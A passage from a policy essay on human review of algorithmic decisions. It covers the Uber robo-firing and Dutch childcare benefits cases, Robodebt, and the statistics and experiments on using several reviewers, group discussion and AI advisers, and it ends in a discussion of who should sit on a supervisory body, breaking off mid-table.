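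The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to Turner (2023), a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes Uber's defence that the two employees followed internal protocols. But according to an account reprinted in the AI Incident Database, they made the decisions remotely from an office in Kraków without hearing the drivers, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

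Two reviewers who must agree can still fail to provide meaningful human involvement, especially when nobody hears from the affected person. If the software flags a driver for irregular trips, the driver may be able to explain a strange route in one sentence, while two employees who review the same data the software used may repeat its mistake.

In an earlier ruling, in April 2021, a court ordered Uber to take back other drivers, who had received no further explanation and no right to appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). That ruling is less informative because Uber had not defended the case, so the court did not have to examine closely what Uber's reviewers did.

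The 2023 ruling also required Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions about drivers, and their general weighting, so that drivers could reasonably challenge those decisions (statement from the drivers' union ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). Uber could not withhold this information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000. Faragher (2023) reports in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* that Uber would owe a further €4,000 for each day of delay.

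### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare allowance case, neither the affected parents nor the officials who checked their files got a proper explanation. The tax administration paid working parents the allowance in advance and could reclaim it later. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay whole years of allowance over small errors, such as a missing receipt. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

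From 2013 to 2019 it also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory.

Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that they got no information about why an application had scored so high. An official might well take the score as a sign of fraud and search the file for any flaw. Without an explanation, the official could not have known that nationality had raised the score, told the parent what needed clearing up, or reported the problem to the model's owner, which prevented correction both in individual cases and in the system.

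Parents learned even less. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The tax administration had stopped their allowances in 2014 and asked for evidence without making clear what was missing. A parent who needed to supply one receipt could therefore send a folder of documents and still fail. Many then waited far beyond the legal deadline for an answer to their objection. When some parents finally received their files in late 2019, officials had blacked out much of the contents.

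The scandal is strong evidence for telling people what they have to respond to. It is less encouraging about appeals, because parents already had a right to object and go to court, and for years this achieved little. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the rule that a small error could cost a parent the whole allowance. A clear letter would have helped parents who could produce the missing receipt, but not those who had made a small mistake, because judges applied that rule.

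The model did not cause everything, since the 232 families came under suspicion through an investigation of their childminding agency. Internal oversight also failed. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax administration warned that it had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The pattern became public largely through journalists, two persistent members of parliament, and a lawyer who represented many of the families. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

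### People who never appeal

A safeguard that depends on complaints protects only the people who complain. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about how platforms moderated their posts. Of these, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had not, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply. People are probably more likely to appeal over rent money than over a deleted post, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many benefit claimants would appeal. But a family that has just lost its income may also have less time, less knowledge of the law and nobody to help with an appeal.

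The organisation can remove some of these obstacles by putting the appeal form in the same envelope as the decision, accepting appeals by telephone, paying for independent advice and continuing payments until it has answered the appeal. Someone else can also make the appeal for the affected person. The framework in *Contestable AI by Design* includes tools that let third parties contest decisions on behalf of individuals and groups.

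These measures would raise the number of appeals, but some people still wouldn't use them. Lyons and colleagues write that contestability should be "the last line of defence". They cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which found that governments had used the existence of appeals to resist oversight and reform. If a city defends a careless system by saying that claimants can always appeal, it makes the people with the least time and money responsible for catching the system's errors.

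### Faults that no single appeal reveals

A claimant can show that her sister lent her money, but she can't see that the system is wrong twice as often about seasonal workers. Even when an appeal exposes a general fault, the remedy may cover only one person. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, court remedies usually concern a decision's effect on specific individuals, not on groups or society.

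Australia's Robodebt scheme had this problem. Lyons and colleagues recount that the country's appeals tribunal overturned some of the debts because of faults in the scheme itself, yet the government kept using it. Many people never contested their debts. The government did not concede that the scheme was unlawful or agree to refund what people had paid until after a class action.

The usual reply is to let people contest a system together. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025) proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. One advantage is that a group can pool evidence. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a 2026 collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides automatically,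 in breach of Article 22. Its economists estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour. These are one side's claims, but a single driver could hardly have made such an estimate from their own payslips.

Collective actions are slow, so the organisation should also learn from ordinary appeals. Staff could record why each successful appeal was upheld and send the reasons to whoever has the power to change the system. If a dozen seasonal workers won because of the same data error, for example, the city could be required to recheck every seasonal worker's withdrawal, including those of people who never appealed. Robodebt suggests this has to be a duty, since the Australian government carried on despite having tribunal decisions that pointed to the fault. Even a strict duty would miss errors that affect only people who do not complain, so the city would also need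 to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

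## Do several reviewers catch more errors than one?

People who never appeal depend on city staff to notice mistakes, so a city may want a second reviewer to protect them. How much the second reviewer helps depends on what the city does when the two reviewers disagree.

In the earlier example, one reviewer read 10,000 proposed benefit withdrawals, caught 40% of the 500 wrong ones and overturned 5% of the 9,500 right ones. Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates reads every file separately, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Both will miss a wrong proposal 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so at least one will catch it 64% of the time. Both will catch it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). At least one reviewer will overturn a right proposal 9.75% of the time, and both will overturn it 0.25% of the time.

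The city can let either reviewer overturn a proposal alone, or it can require both to agree:

| | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals overturned | Wrongful withdrawals that go through | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 475 | 300 | 775 |
| Two, either may overturn | 320 | 926 | 180 | 1,106 |
| Two, both must agree | 80 | 24 | 420 | 444 |

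Requiring two reviewers to agree before overturning a proposal is the only kind of review in the table that leads to fewer mistakes than no review. When the system is 95% accurate, review reduces mistakes only if it is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a right one, and two reviewers are 64 times as likely to agree on overturning a wrong one. But this rule lets through more than twice as many wrongful withdrawals as the "either" rule.

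### How impact changes the voting rule

Suppose a wrongful withdrawal is *h* times as harmful as a wrongful override. Total harm is then 180*h* + 926 if either reviewer alone may overturn a decision, and 420*h* + 24 if both must agree. The "either" rule does less harm when 240*h* is greater than 902, or when *h* is above about 3.8. *h* is probably far above that for rent money and may be below it for a small supplement. A higher impact can therefore change how the reviewers' votes should be combined, as well as how many reviewers are needed.

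A single reviewer's results lie exactly halfway between those of the two rules, so under these assumptions, and leaving salaries aside, one reviewer is never the best choice. The city should require agreement below 3.8 and let either reviewer overturn above it.

The threshold moves with the quality of the system. With *p* again standing for the share of wrong outputs, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the rate of wrongful overrides, the "either" rule is better when:

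*h* > [(1 − *p*) × *w* × (1 − *w*)] ÷ [*p* × *c* × (1 − *c*)]

If the system were 99% accurate and the reviewers no better than before, the threshold would rise from 3.8 to almost 20. A more accurate system strengthens the case for requiring agreement before an override, unless the reviewers improve too.

Under the AI Act's two-person check, both reviewers must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, so either one can override the match alone. This suits a decision that could lead to an arrest.

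The two rules also take different amounts of reviewing time. If both reviewers must agree, the second needs to read only the 675 files that the first wants to overturn, which takes about 113 hours at ten minutes a file. If either may overturn, the second has to read the 9,325 files that the first approved, which takes about 1,550 hours, or 13 hours for each of the 120 extra wrongful withdrawals prevented. But a second reviewer who receives only files of one kind knows what the first reviewer decided. The city could hide the first reviewer's decisions by mixing in other files. Adding 675 randomly chosen files to the 675 disputed ones would bring the total to 225 hours, still far less than a full second reading.

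Another option is a tie-breaker, which the EDPS checklist recommends. The two reviewers in the example would disagree on about 1,140 files. If a third person with the same rates settled these, the city would catch 176 wrong proposals and overturn 69 right ones. Suppose instead that the third person telephoned the claimants and, like the appeals reviewer in the earlier example, corrected 80% of the disputed wrong proposals and overturned 5% of the disputed right ones. The city would then catch 272 wrong proposals and still overturn only 69 right ones. This would do less harm than the "either" rule unless a wrongful withdrawal is about 18 times as bad as a wrongful override. The third review would take another 380 hours at 20 minutes a file.

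### When both reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can achieve all of these gains without working together. *When two heads are better than one* (Brennan and Enns, 2014) distinguishes the benefit of working together from the purely statistical benefit of two independent attempts. The statistical benefit shrinks when the attempts are not really independent.

Suppose that half of the 500 wrong proposals leave some clue in the file, and that the other half leave none because, for example, only the claimant knows that her "income" was a loan from her sister. A reviewer who catches 80% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones still catches 200. A second, similar reviewer would raise the total to 240, compared with 320 in the table, and even ten such reviewers could not catch more than 250. The second reviewer would now need 39 hours of reading to prevent each extra wrongful withdrawal.

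In general, if *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' catches, the second reviewer raises the number of errors caught under the "either" rule by 500 × *c* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*). That is 120 more errors when their catches are unrelated (*r* = 0), 40 in the example with hidden errors (*r* = ⅔), and none when they always catch the same errors (*r* = 1). To estimate *r*, a city would have to plant known errors and record which errors each reviewer caught.

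Two people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners, neural networks and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. All three had similarly high accuracy, but the super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and tended to say that two photographs showed the same person, while the examiners worked slowly and favoured neither answer. Two super-recognisers checking the same match might therefore agree on a false identification that an examiner would have questioned.

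### Groups that discuss each case

Many panels discuss a case and decide it together. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this with 326 online workers in the United States. The participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone chose the same answer. All participants first practised on other cases and learned how often they and the tool had been right.

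Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The tool was right in 56.7% of the cases from which the researchers drew. But groups and individuals reached almost the same accuracy in different ways:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the tool's prediction when it was wrong | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected the tool's prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |

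Discussion made people less likely to depart from the tool in both situations. A rule requiring agreement before any override would have a similar effect, but this experiment required groups to agree on every answer, whether or not it matched the tool's. In the chat logs, some groups went with the tool when members could not persuade each other, which may explain the result.

This matters for any panel that has not decided what happens when its members disagree. If the system's proposal goes through by default, the panel has in effect adopted the rule suited to low-stakes decisions, even though the decision may affect somebody's rent. The panel could easily set the opposite default, so that a withdrawal can't go ahead while any member still has doubts about it.

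Discussion clearly narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Individuals were right about 48% of the time for Black defendants and 62% for white ones, whereas groups were right 57% and 59% of the time. Groups were not significantly fairer on other measures, such as how often they predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. They were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's prediction. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to do so when one member feels sure the tool is wrong, and to accept its answer when everyone has only a weak opinion.

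This task gave panels little to work with, so the results do not show that panels are useless. In a pilot study, people without the tool were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Group members all saw the same eight facts, so nobody could add what they had learned from a telephone call or ten years of experience. They also saw the tool's prediction before forming their own view.

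### Adding a second opinion or more AI advisers

An organisation could also leave the decision with one reviewer and show that person a second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model advised them and was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw how another worker had judged the same review without AI.

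People with a second opinion accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they generally took longer. A second opinion that contradicted the model made people less likely to follow the model, whether or not it was right. In the second experiment, with 516 participants, attributing the opinion to a person rather than to another AI model made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that received second opinions.

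Poor advice was part of the problem. In one version, the second opinion agreed with the model on only 30% of the reviews. Since the model was right about 75% of them, the second opinion could have been right about at most 55%. A second reviewer that inaccurate would do more harm than good under most rules, and the participants had no direct way of knowing how poor the advice was.

The third experiment let 336 people decide when to ask for a second opinion. The trade-off remained across everyone who had this option. People who asked at least once did better than comparable people without the option, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. In that case, they accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. This is a promising sign that people can sometimes tell when they need help. The option would not help with the sister's loan, because the reviewer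 sees no reason to ask.

An organisation short of staff might prefer to add AI systems rather than people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They recorded their own answer first, then read the advice and gave a final answer. Each adviser was right exactly 70% of the time, but the cases they got right only partly overlapped.

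In two of the three tasks, participants made better decisions with three advisers than with one. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, participants were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

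The greatest danger came from advisers that agreed on a wrong answer. The table below shows how often participants who had started with the right answer kept it when most or all of three advisers were wrong:

| | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser was often enough for people to keep a correct judgement. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible because the panel was right more often than the participants. But the reviewer matters most when all the systems make the same mistake, and most of these participants gave way in those cases. Systems trained on similar data are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A city that asks three similar models about a claimant's "income" may get the same wrong answer three times and treat it as confirmation.

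### Checks made separately

Reviewers who judge separately have a better record. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, tested people and software on a difficult set of face comparisons. Individual scores varied widely, even among professionals. The averaged ratings of several forensic examiners were substantially more accurate than the ratings of examiners working alone. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored above the median examiner, and combining it with one examiner gave better results than combining two examiners.

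Averaging ratings takes into account how sure each examiner is, which a vote does not. If one examiner is almost certain that two faces differ and another leans slightly towards a match, the average will be closer to the confident examiner's view, whereas in a vote the two would count equally. Benefits reviewers could similarly record how sure they are, but the city would first have to check that its confident reviewers are right more often.

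One test of the "either" rule is a laboratory search task in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Sixty people searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among Fs. One image in ten contained an E. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and in this experiment neither could see the other's marks.

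People working alone found 40% of the targets, which happens to be the benefits reviewer's catch rate. Two independent people at that rate should find about 64% together, and the pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised roughly as many false alarms as expected, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone. False alarms were rare enough, at about one per 200 images for someone working alone, that accepting every mark from either inspector made sense. The benefits reviewer overturns one right proposal in 20, so accepting every overturn from either of two reviewers would give the city a much higher rate of false alarms.

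Results from hospitals are less encouraging. Two radiologists often read the same mammogram, and Cymek reviews studies of whether this finds more cancers. Some found a small gain over one reader and others found no difference, while one reported that false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. In another study, second readers who did not know the first reader's result detected slightly more cancers than those who did, and raised slightly more false alarms.

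Nurses and doctors also double-check medication. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), an article by a consultancy, reports that a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this helps, though that doesn't prove it fails. The article also distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second person already knows the first person's answer. A nurse who hears "that's 5 millilitres, right?" is likely to look for 5 millilitres. A hospital or a city therefore can't assume that a second person who signed off checked the work independently.

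### Reduced effort when someone else is checking

A second reviewer may also make the first one less careful. Psychologists use the term social loafing for people putting less effort into a task because they share it with others. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than those working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person alone.

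A second reviewer can still help despite loafing of this size. If each benefits reviewer's catch rate fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, the "either" rule would still catch 255 wrong proposals, compared with 200 for one reviewer at full effort. The whole gain would disappear only if the reviewers also tended to miss the same errors, or if their catch rate was already so high that a second person could add little.

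When participants in that study expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. A city could apply this by recording each reviewer's judgement under their own name and telling them how many planted errors they caught. If the file records only a joint decision, neither reviewer has this incentive to check carefully.

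Seeing a colleague's work can also reduce effort. In a second experiment with 57 people, Cymek showed the second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, so the "partner" missed all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Second inspectors did not find significantly fewer of the missed targets than people working alone, and pairs still found about twice as many as individuals in that last part. But no marks appeared on those images, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people search an image on which a colleague has already found something.

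Other experiments that Cymek reviews found more loafing. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, participants checked chemical products while doing other tasks, and those who saw a reliable partner's results did far fewer checks of their own. People who couldn't see their partner's results did not loaf. Benefits caseworkers, who also answer phone calls and write correspondence, are probably more like the people doing several tasks than someone searching for one letter.

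A single reviewer of an AI system is already a second checker, after the system itself. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot found almost 95% of them but missed five near the end. On average, students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five, and students who followed the robot found 3.3.

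Both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of every board and rated their effort as high. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. An audit that records only whether a caseworker opened every document, or how long the file stayed on the screen, could miss this.

### Whether to judge separately or together

These experiments used different tasks, so they do not directly compare separate judgement with discussion, but their results fit the same explanation. Having two people judge separately helps when both can see the clues and either might overlook them, as with a letter in a noisy image or a missing page in a claimant's file. Early discussion can reduce this benefit by drawing everyone towards the first opinion, which often comes from the AI system.

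Discussion is more useful when people know different things. Kämmer (2023), in *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process*, points out that teams can draw on more knowledge and memory than one person, and cites studies in which pairs and larger groups diagnosed patients better than individuals. Kämmer also lists the risks, including loafing, a biased search for information and groupthink. In a benefits office, one reviewer may know that a particular employer reports wages late, and the other may have spoken to the claimant. If they voted separately without talking, neither would learn what the other knew.

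A sensible procedure would therefore have each reviewer read the file and record a decision, a reason and a degree of confidence without seeing the other's answer. The reviewers would then discuss only the cases on which they disagreed, about 11% of the files in the example. If they still disagreed about a withdrawal that could leave someone without a home, the payments would continue until somebody had asked the claimant for the missing facts. If the payment were only a small supplement, the city might withdraw it unless both reviewers objected.

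Recording an opinion first does not fully protect it from other people's influence or an AI's. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study recorded their answers first but still abandoned most of their correct ones when three AI advisers contradicted them. The city should therefore keep the original judgements and check how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after discussion.

### What remains untested with officials

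Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers who spent an hour or less on the task and could lose only a small bonus. Chiang and colleagues' groups were anonymous strangers, whereas two officials in the same office may have worked together for years, and one may write the other's performance review. In interview studies that Cymek cites, health workers described deferring to authority during double checks, feeling less responsible, and neglecting the check under time pressure. A junior caseworker might likewise hesitate to overrule a manager, which would leave the decision to the manager alone even under an "either" rule.

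Laboratory experiments could also understate loafing, because participants know someone is watching them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that the circuit-board researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and want to test skilled workers in real workplaces. But professionals might also do better than students, since they know more and care about the result.

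A city could test whether a second reviewer helps by planting known errors and assigning them at random to one reviewer, two separate reviewers or two who discuss each file. If a second independent reviewer raised the catch rate from 40% to 64%, the city would need about 65 planted errors for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If shared blind spots limited the increase to 48%, as in the example with hidden errors, it would need about 600 for each. The test would also have to include many correct proposals, as a test of a single reviewer would.

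## Who should sit on the supervisory body?

A second reviewer who thinks like the first mostly finds errors that the first has already found. In the benefits example where half of the 500 wrong proposals left no clue in the file, adding a second caseworker raised the number caught only from 200 to 240. If the city instead added a welfare-rights adviser, that person might catch only half of the visible errors but also 30% of the hidden ones, because advisers know to ask about a one-off transfer from a relative. The adviser alone would catch 200 errors, the same as the first caseworker, but the two together would catch 300 if either could overturn a proposal. These numbers are invented, and the adviser might also overturn more correct proposals, but the choice of second reviewer can matter as much as the decision to have one.

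### What different members can contribute

The right members depend on the kind of oversight they will do. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who audit or reverse it later. A doctor who chooses treatments with an AI system has to know medicine and how to work with the system, while the hospital's auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. A caseworker who reads benefit files needs to know the benefit, but someone looking for a pattern of errors among seasonal workers needs to know how to analyse thousands of outcomes.

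Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three ways human oversight could make decisions fairer: people may correct bias and error, answer for the result, and respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. It is hard to find one person who can do all three. A statistician may find bias without speaking to a claimant, and a junior caseworker may understand a claimant's situation well but have no authority to answer for the decision. The paper's example of empathy is a teacher who asks why a student is doing badly and learns of an undiagnosed disability or younger siblings to look after, which a panel of data scientists would be unlikely to find out from the student's marks.

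A supervisory body can be independent without being diverse, and vice versa. A member from outside the organisation has less to lose by reporting a fault, but may have the same education and assumptions as everyone inside. A diverse group of employees may notice more faults, but they may all fear the same manager and so be reluctant to report them.

Members from affected groups bring knowledge of what happens after a decision. Someone who has lived on a benefit may know that claimants don't open a certain kind of letter, or that a form has no place to declare a loan. This knowledge is useful to a body that oversees the whole system, but harder to use in individual cases, because the member would see the bank statements of a stranger or possibly a neighbour.

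### Laux's "institutionalised distrust"

Laux designs oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. They may lack the skill to find errors or have reasons not to look for them, such as boredom, time pressure or, for an outside auditor, the hope of another contract. This approach, called "institutionalised distrust", comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts overrule governments because people in power might misuse it. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that these precautions give citizens good reason to trust the system.

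Laux condenses Sztompka's list of democratic principles into six for AI oversight, mainly in public bodies:

- **Justification:** the organisation shows that its overseers are competent, preferably with tests of the kind Green proposes.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so that one biased or corrupt person can't settle the matter alone.
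- **Limited powers:** separate bodies with comparable technical skill check each other.
- **Accountability:** affected people can appeal or go to court, and the law might make overseers liable for negligence.
- **Transparency:** the organisation publishes how its oversight works and how well overseers do in tests, in terms that laypeople can follow. It also discloses any AI that the overseers use.

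Laux expects all six to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. Rotation may even reduce competence by removing auditors soon after they have learned how a system works, so Laux recommends combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. The effect of collective decisions on competence is also uncertain, since a diverse group can outperform experts in favourable conditions but can also polarise or amplify its members' errors. Laux did not test these theoretical expectations.

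Laux also questions the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches, which was already in the draft law. Laux argues that if the check is meant to improve judgement, it should include a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their opinions. This seems too strong, since a second reviewer can catch errors the first missed if either may stop the decision.

Requiring two members to agree can also protect against corruption better than requiring a majority of three. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure to approve a match. The chance that enough members give in is 1% if two members must both approve the match, and 2.8% if two votes out of three are enough. These figures assume that the pressures on each member are unrelated. If the same manager decides whether all the members keep their jobs, adding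 another employee provides little protection.

### How Canada chooses outside reviewers

Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review of AI systems before launch, a reviewer needs any necessary security clearance and either at least five years of relevant work experience or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. The expertise should cover technical fields, such as machine learning or statistics, and ethical ones, such as privacy, public policy or inclusion.

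Reviewers can come from other parts of government, universities, private firms or civil society, including advocacy groups and trade unions. A department can also use an advisory board that the Treasury Board Secretariat specifies. The guide strongly recommends several experts even where only one is required, because one person can rarely judge both a model's statistics and its ethics.

The department finds and selects the reviewers. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include earlier work on the system, personal or professional ties, and payment for the review. Payment is allowed, but it should be fair, documented and made to the reviewer's institution where possible. The guide advises departments to choose outsiders and to be careful about reviewing each other's systems, because they might go easy on each other. If the department and a reviewer can't resolve a conflict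 of interest, that person should not do the review.

Besides the impact assessment, data, bias tests and training plans, reviewers examine:

- whether the department has legal authority to collect the personal data
- whether the model suits its intended use
- security and plans for managing risks once the system is running
- who is responsible for the system.

Reviewers should have access to the model where possible but do not have to reproduce its results. Their report gives their names and affiliations and separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department publishes the report in English and French, and must justify publishing only a summary, for example on grounds of security or privacy. The guide encourages departments to publish their response too, but does not require it, so readers may learn that a reviewer found a serious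 problem without learning what the department did about it.

The scheme is strong on transparency by Laux's standards, but weaker on how reviewers are selected. The department chooses who will judge its work, and the guide sets no limit on how often it can choose the same person, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient.

The expertise requirement also has a gap, because a disability-benefit system could meet it with a data scientist and a privacy specialist who had never seen a disability claim. They might establish that the model treats groups equally but miss that it requires medical evidence many claimants can't get. Somebody from an affected group might notice, but the guide recommends involving such groups only "where possible", with the same wording at Levels II, III and IV.

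### Which decision-makers people accept

Membership may also affect whether people accept a decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied the more basic question of whether having a human decision-maker helps at all. They interviewed 21 people who rent out homes to tourists about a system Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday rentals. Nineteen judged the decision-maker's ability by whether a civil servant was involved and how much the AI did alone. Eight thought civil servants could correct the system's errors. One said that a database might be out of date and that somebody should check it.

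Yurrita and colleagues then ran an experiment with 223 online participants, who each read one version of a similar scenario. In some versions, the AI system alone decided whether to send the owner a warning, while in others it flagged a property and a civil servant decided. The versions also varied in whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether it drew on public records or camera footage.

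Participants gave the decision-maker higher ratings when a civil servant was involved. The table below uses eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in ratings explained by the difference between the two arrangements. By convention, an η² of 0.14 or more is a large effect.

| What participants rated | Effect of including a civil servant (η²) |
|---|---|
| Ability (the skills to decide well) | 0.32 |
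| Integrity (following acceptable principles) | 0.24 |
| Benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) | 0.18 |

The integrity result came from an analysis that Yurrita and colleagues had not planned in advance. Benevolence ratings remained low even with a civil servant, averaging −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Each extra point for ability was associated with a fairness rating 0.42 points higher, and each extra point for integrity with a rating 0.63 points higher. Benevolence had no significant effect on fairness ratings after accounting for ability and integrity.

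Some earlier experiments found no significant improvement from adding a human. Yurrita and colleagues suggest the human's role may explain the difference, because the people in those experiments supervised the AI's decisions, while the civil servant in their own experiment made the decision. If so, a city might gain more acceptance by giving its reviewer real power over the decision than by recruiting a more impressive reviewer. But the experiment did not compare different kinds of civil servants, and participants judged a fictional case about someone else's property.

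The best evidence comparing kinds of members comes from social media. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove controversial posts. Each participant saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. They rated satisfaction, trust, fairness and whether the decision-maker should have this authority. The ratings added up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

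| Expert panel compared with | Difference in legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | +1.81 |
| Jury of users | +1.68 |
| Paid contractor | +1.02 (could be chance) |

Pan and colleagues expected the jury to do best, because jurors are independent of the company and represent its users. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the company would not vet them well enough. Few people gave independence as a reason for their choice, including only 8% of those who considered the expert panel the most impartial. Participants cared more about training and about having several people decide, though one asked what the experts were experts in.

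Whether people agreed with a decision mattered much more than who had made it, changing the score by up to 7.4 points. A city should therefore not expect that appointing a distinguished panel will make claimants accept losing their benefits.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a decision about whether online content was harmfully misleading, and to rate the legitimacy of different groups that might make it. A panel of three experts in the subject scored 4.17 on a seven-point scale. Compared with the experts, journalists scored 0.45 points lower, an algorithm 1.20 lower, and the head of the social media company 1.39 lower, the same as a coin flip.

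Respondents rated small juries of laypeople with no special qualifications as less legitimate than experts but more legitimate than the algorithm. Juries gained legitimacy if they were larger, politically balanced or nationally representative, if their members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, or if they discussed the content. Respondents rated juries with the best combination of these features about as legitimate as experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above small, unqualified lay juries.

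This gives some support to including ordinary people, provided the organisation prepares them. But the decisions had not harmed the lay jurors themselves. A claimant may value a panel member who has lived on the same benefit more than a Facebook user values another Facebook user, a possibility that neither moderation study tested.

### Acceptance and accuracy are different

None of these three studies measured whether the chosen people catch more errors. Pan and colleagues assigned the decisions at random, so their "expert panel" was no more accurate than their "jury", but participants still preferred it. An organisation could exploit this preference by appointing respected experts who have too little time to read the files, which would make people more willing to accept the decisions without improving them.

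Some evidence suggests that laypeople can judge information accurately. In a study of Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add corrections to posts, notes on COVID-19 vaccine information agreed with expert judgement about 97.5% of the time, according to an article from MIT Sloan. That rate is high, but it doesn't show how many misleading posts never received a note. Lay members of a benefits panel would similarly have to find wrong decisions that nobody had questioned, as well as judge the ones somebody had.

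| Membership rule | Evidence that it catches more errors | Evidence that people accept it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Some: Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did best at tasks where people alone beat the AI | Experts beat basic lay juries in both moderation studies | Fewer experienced staff for other work |
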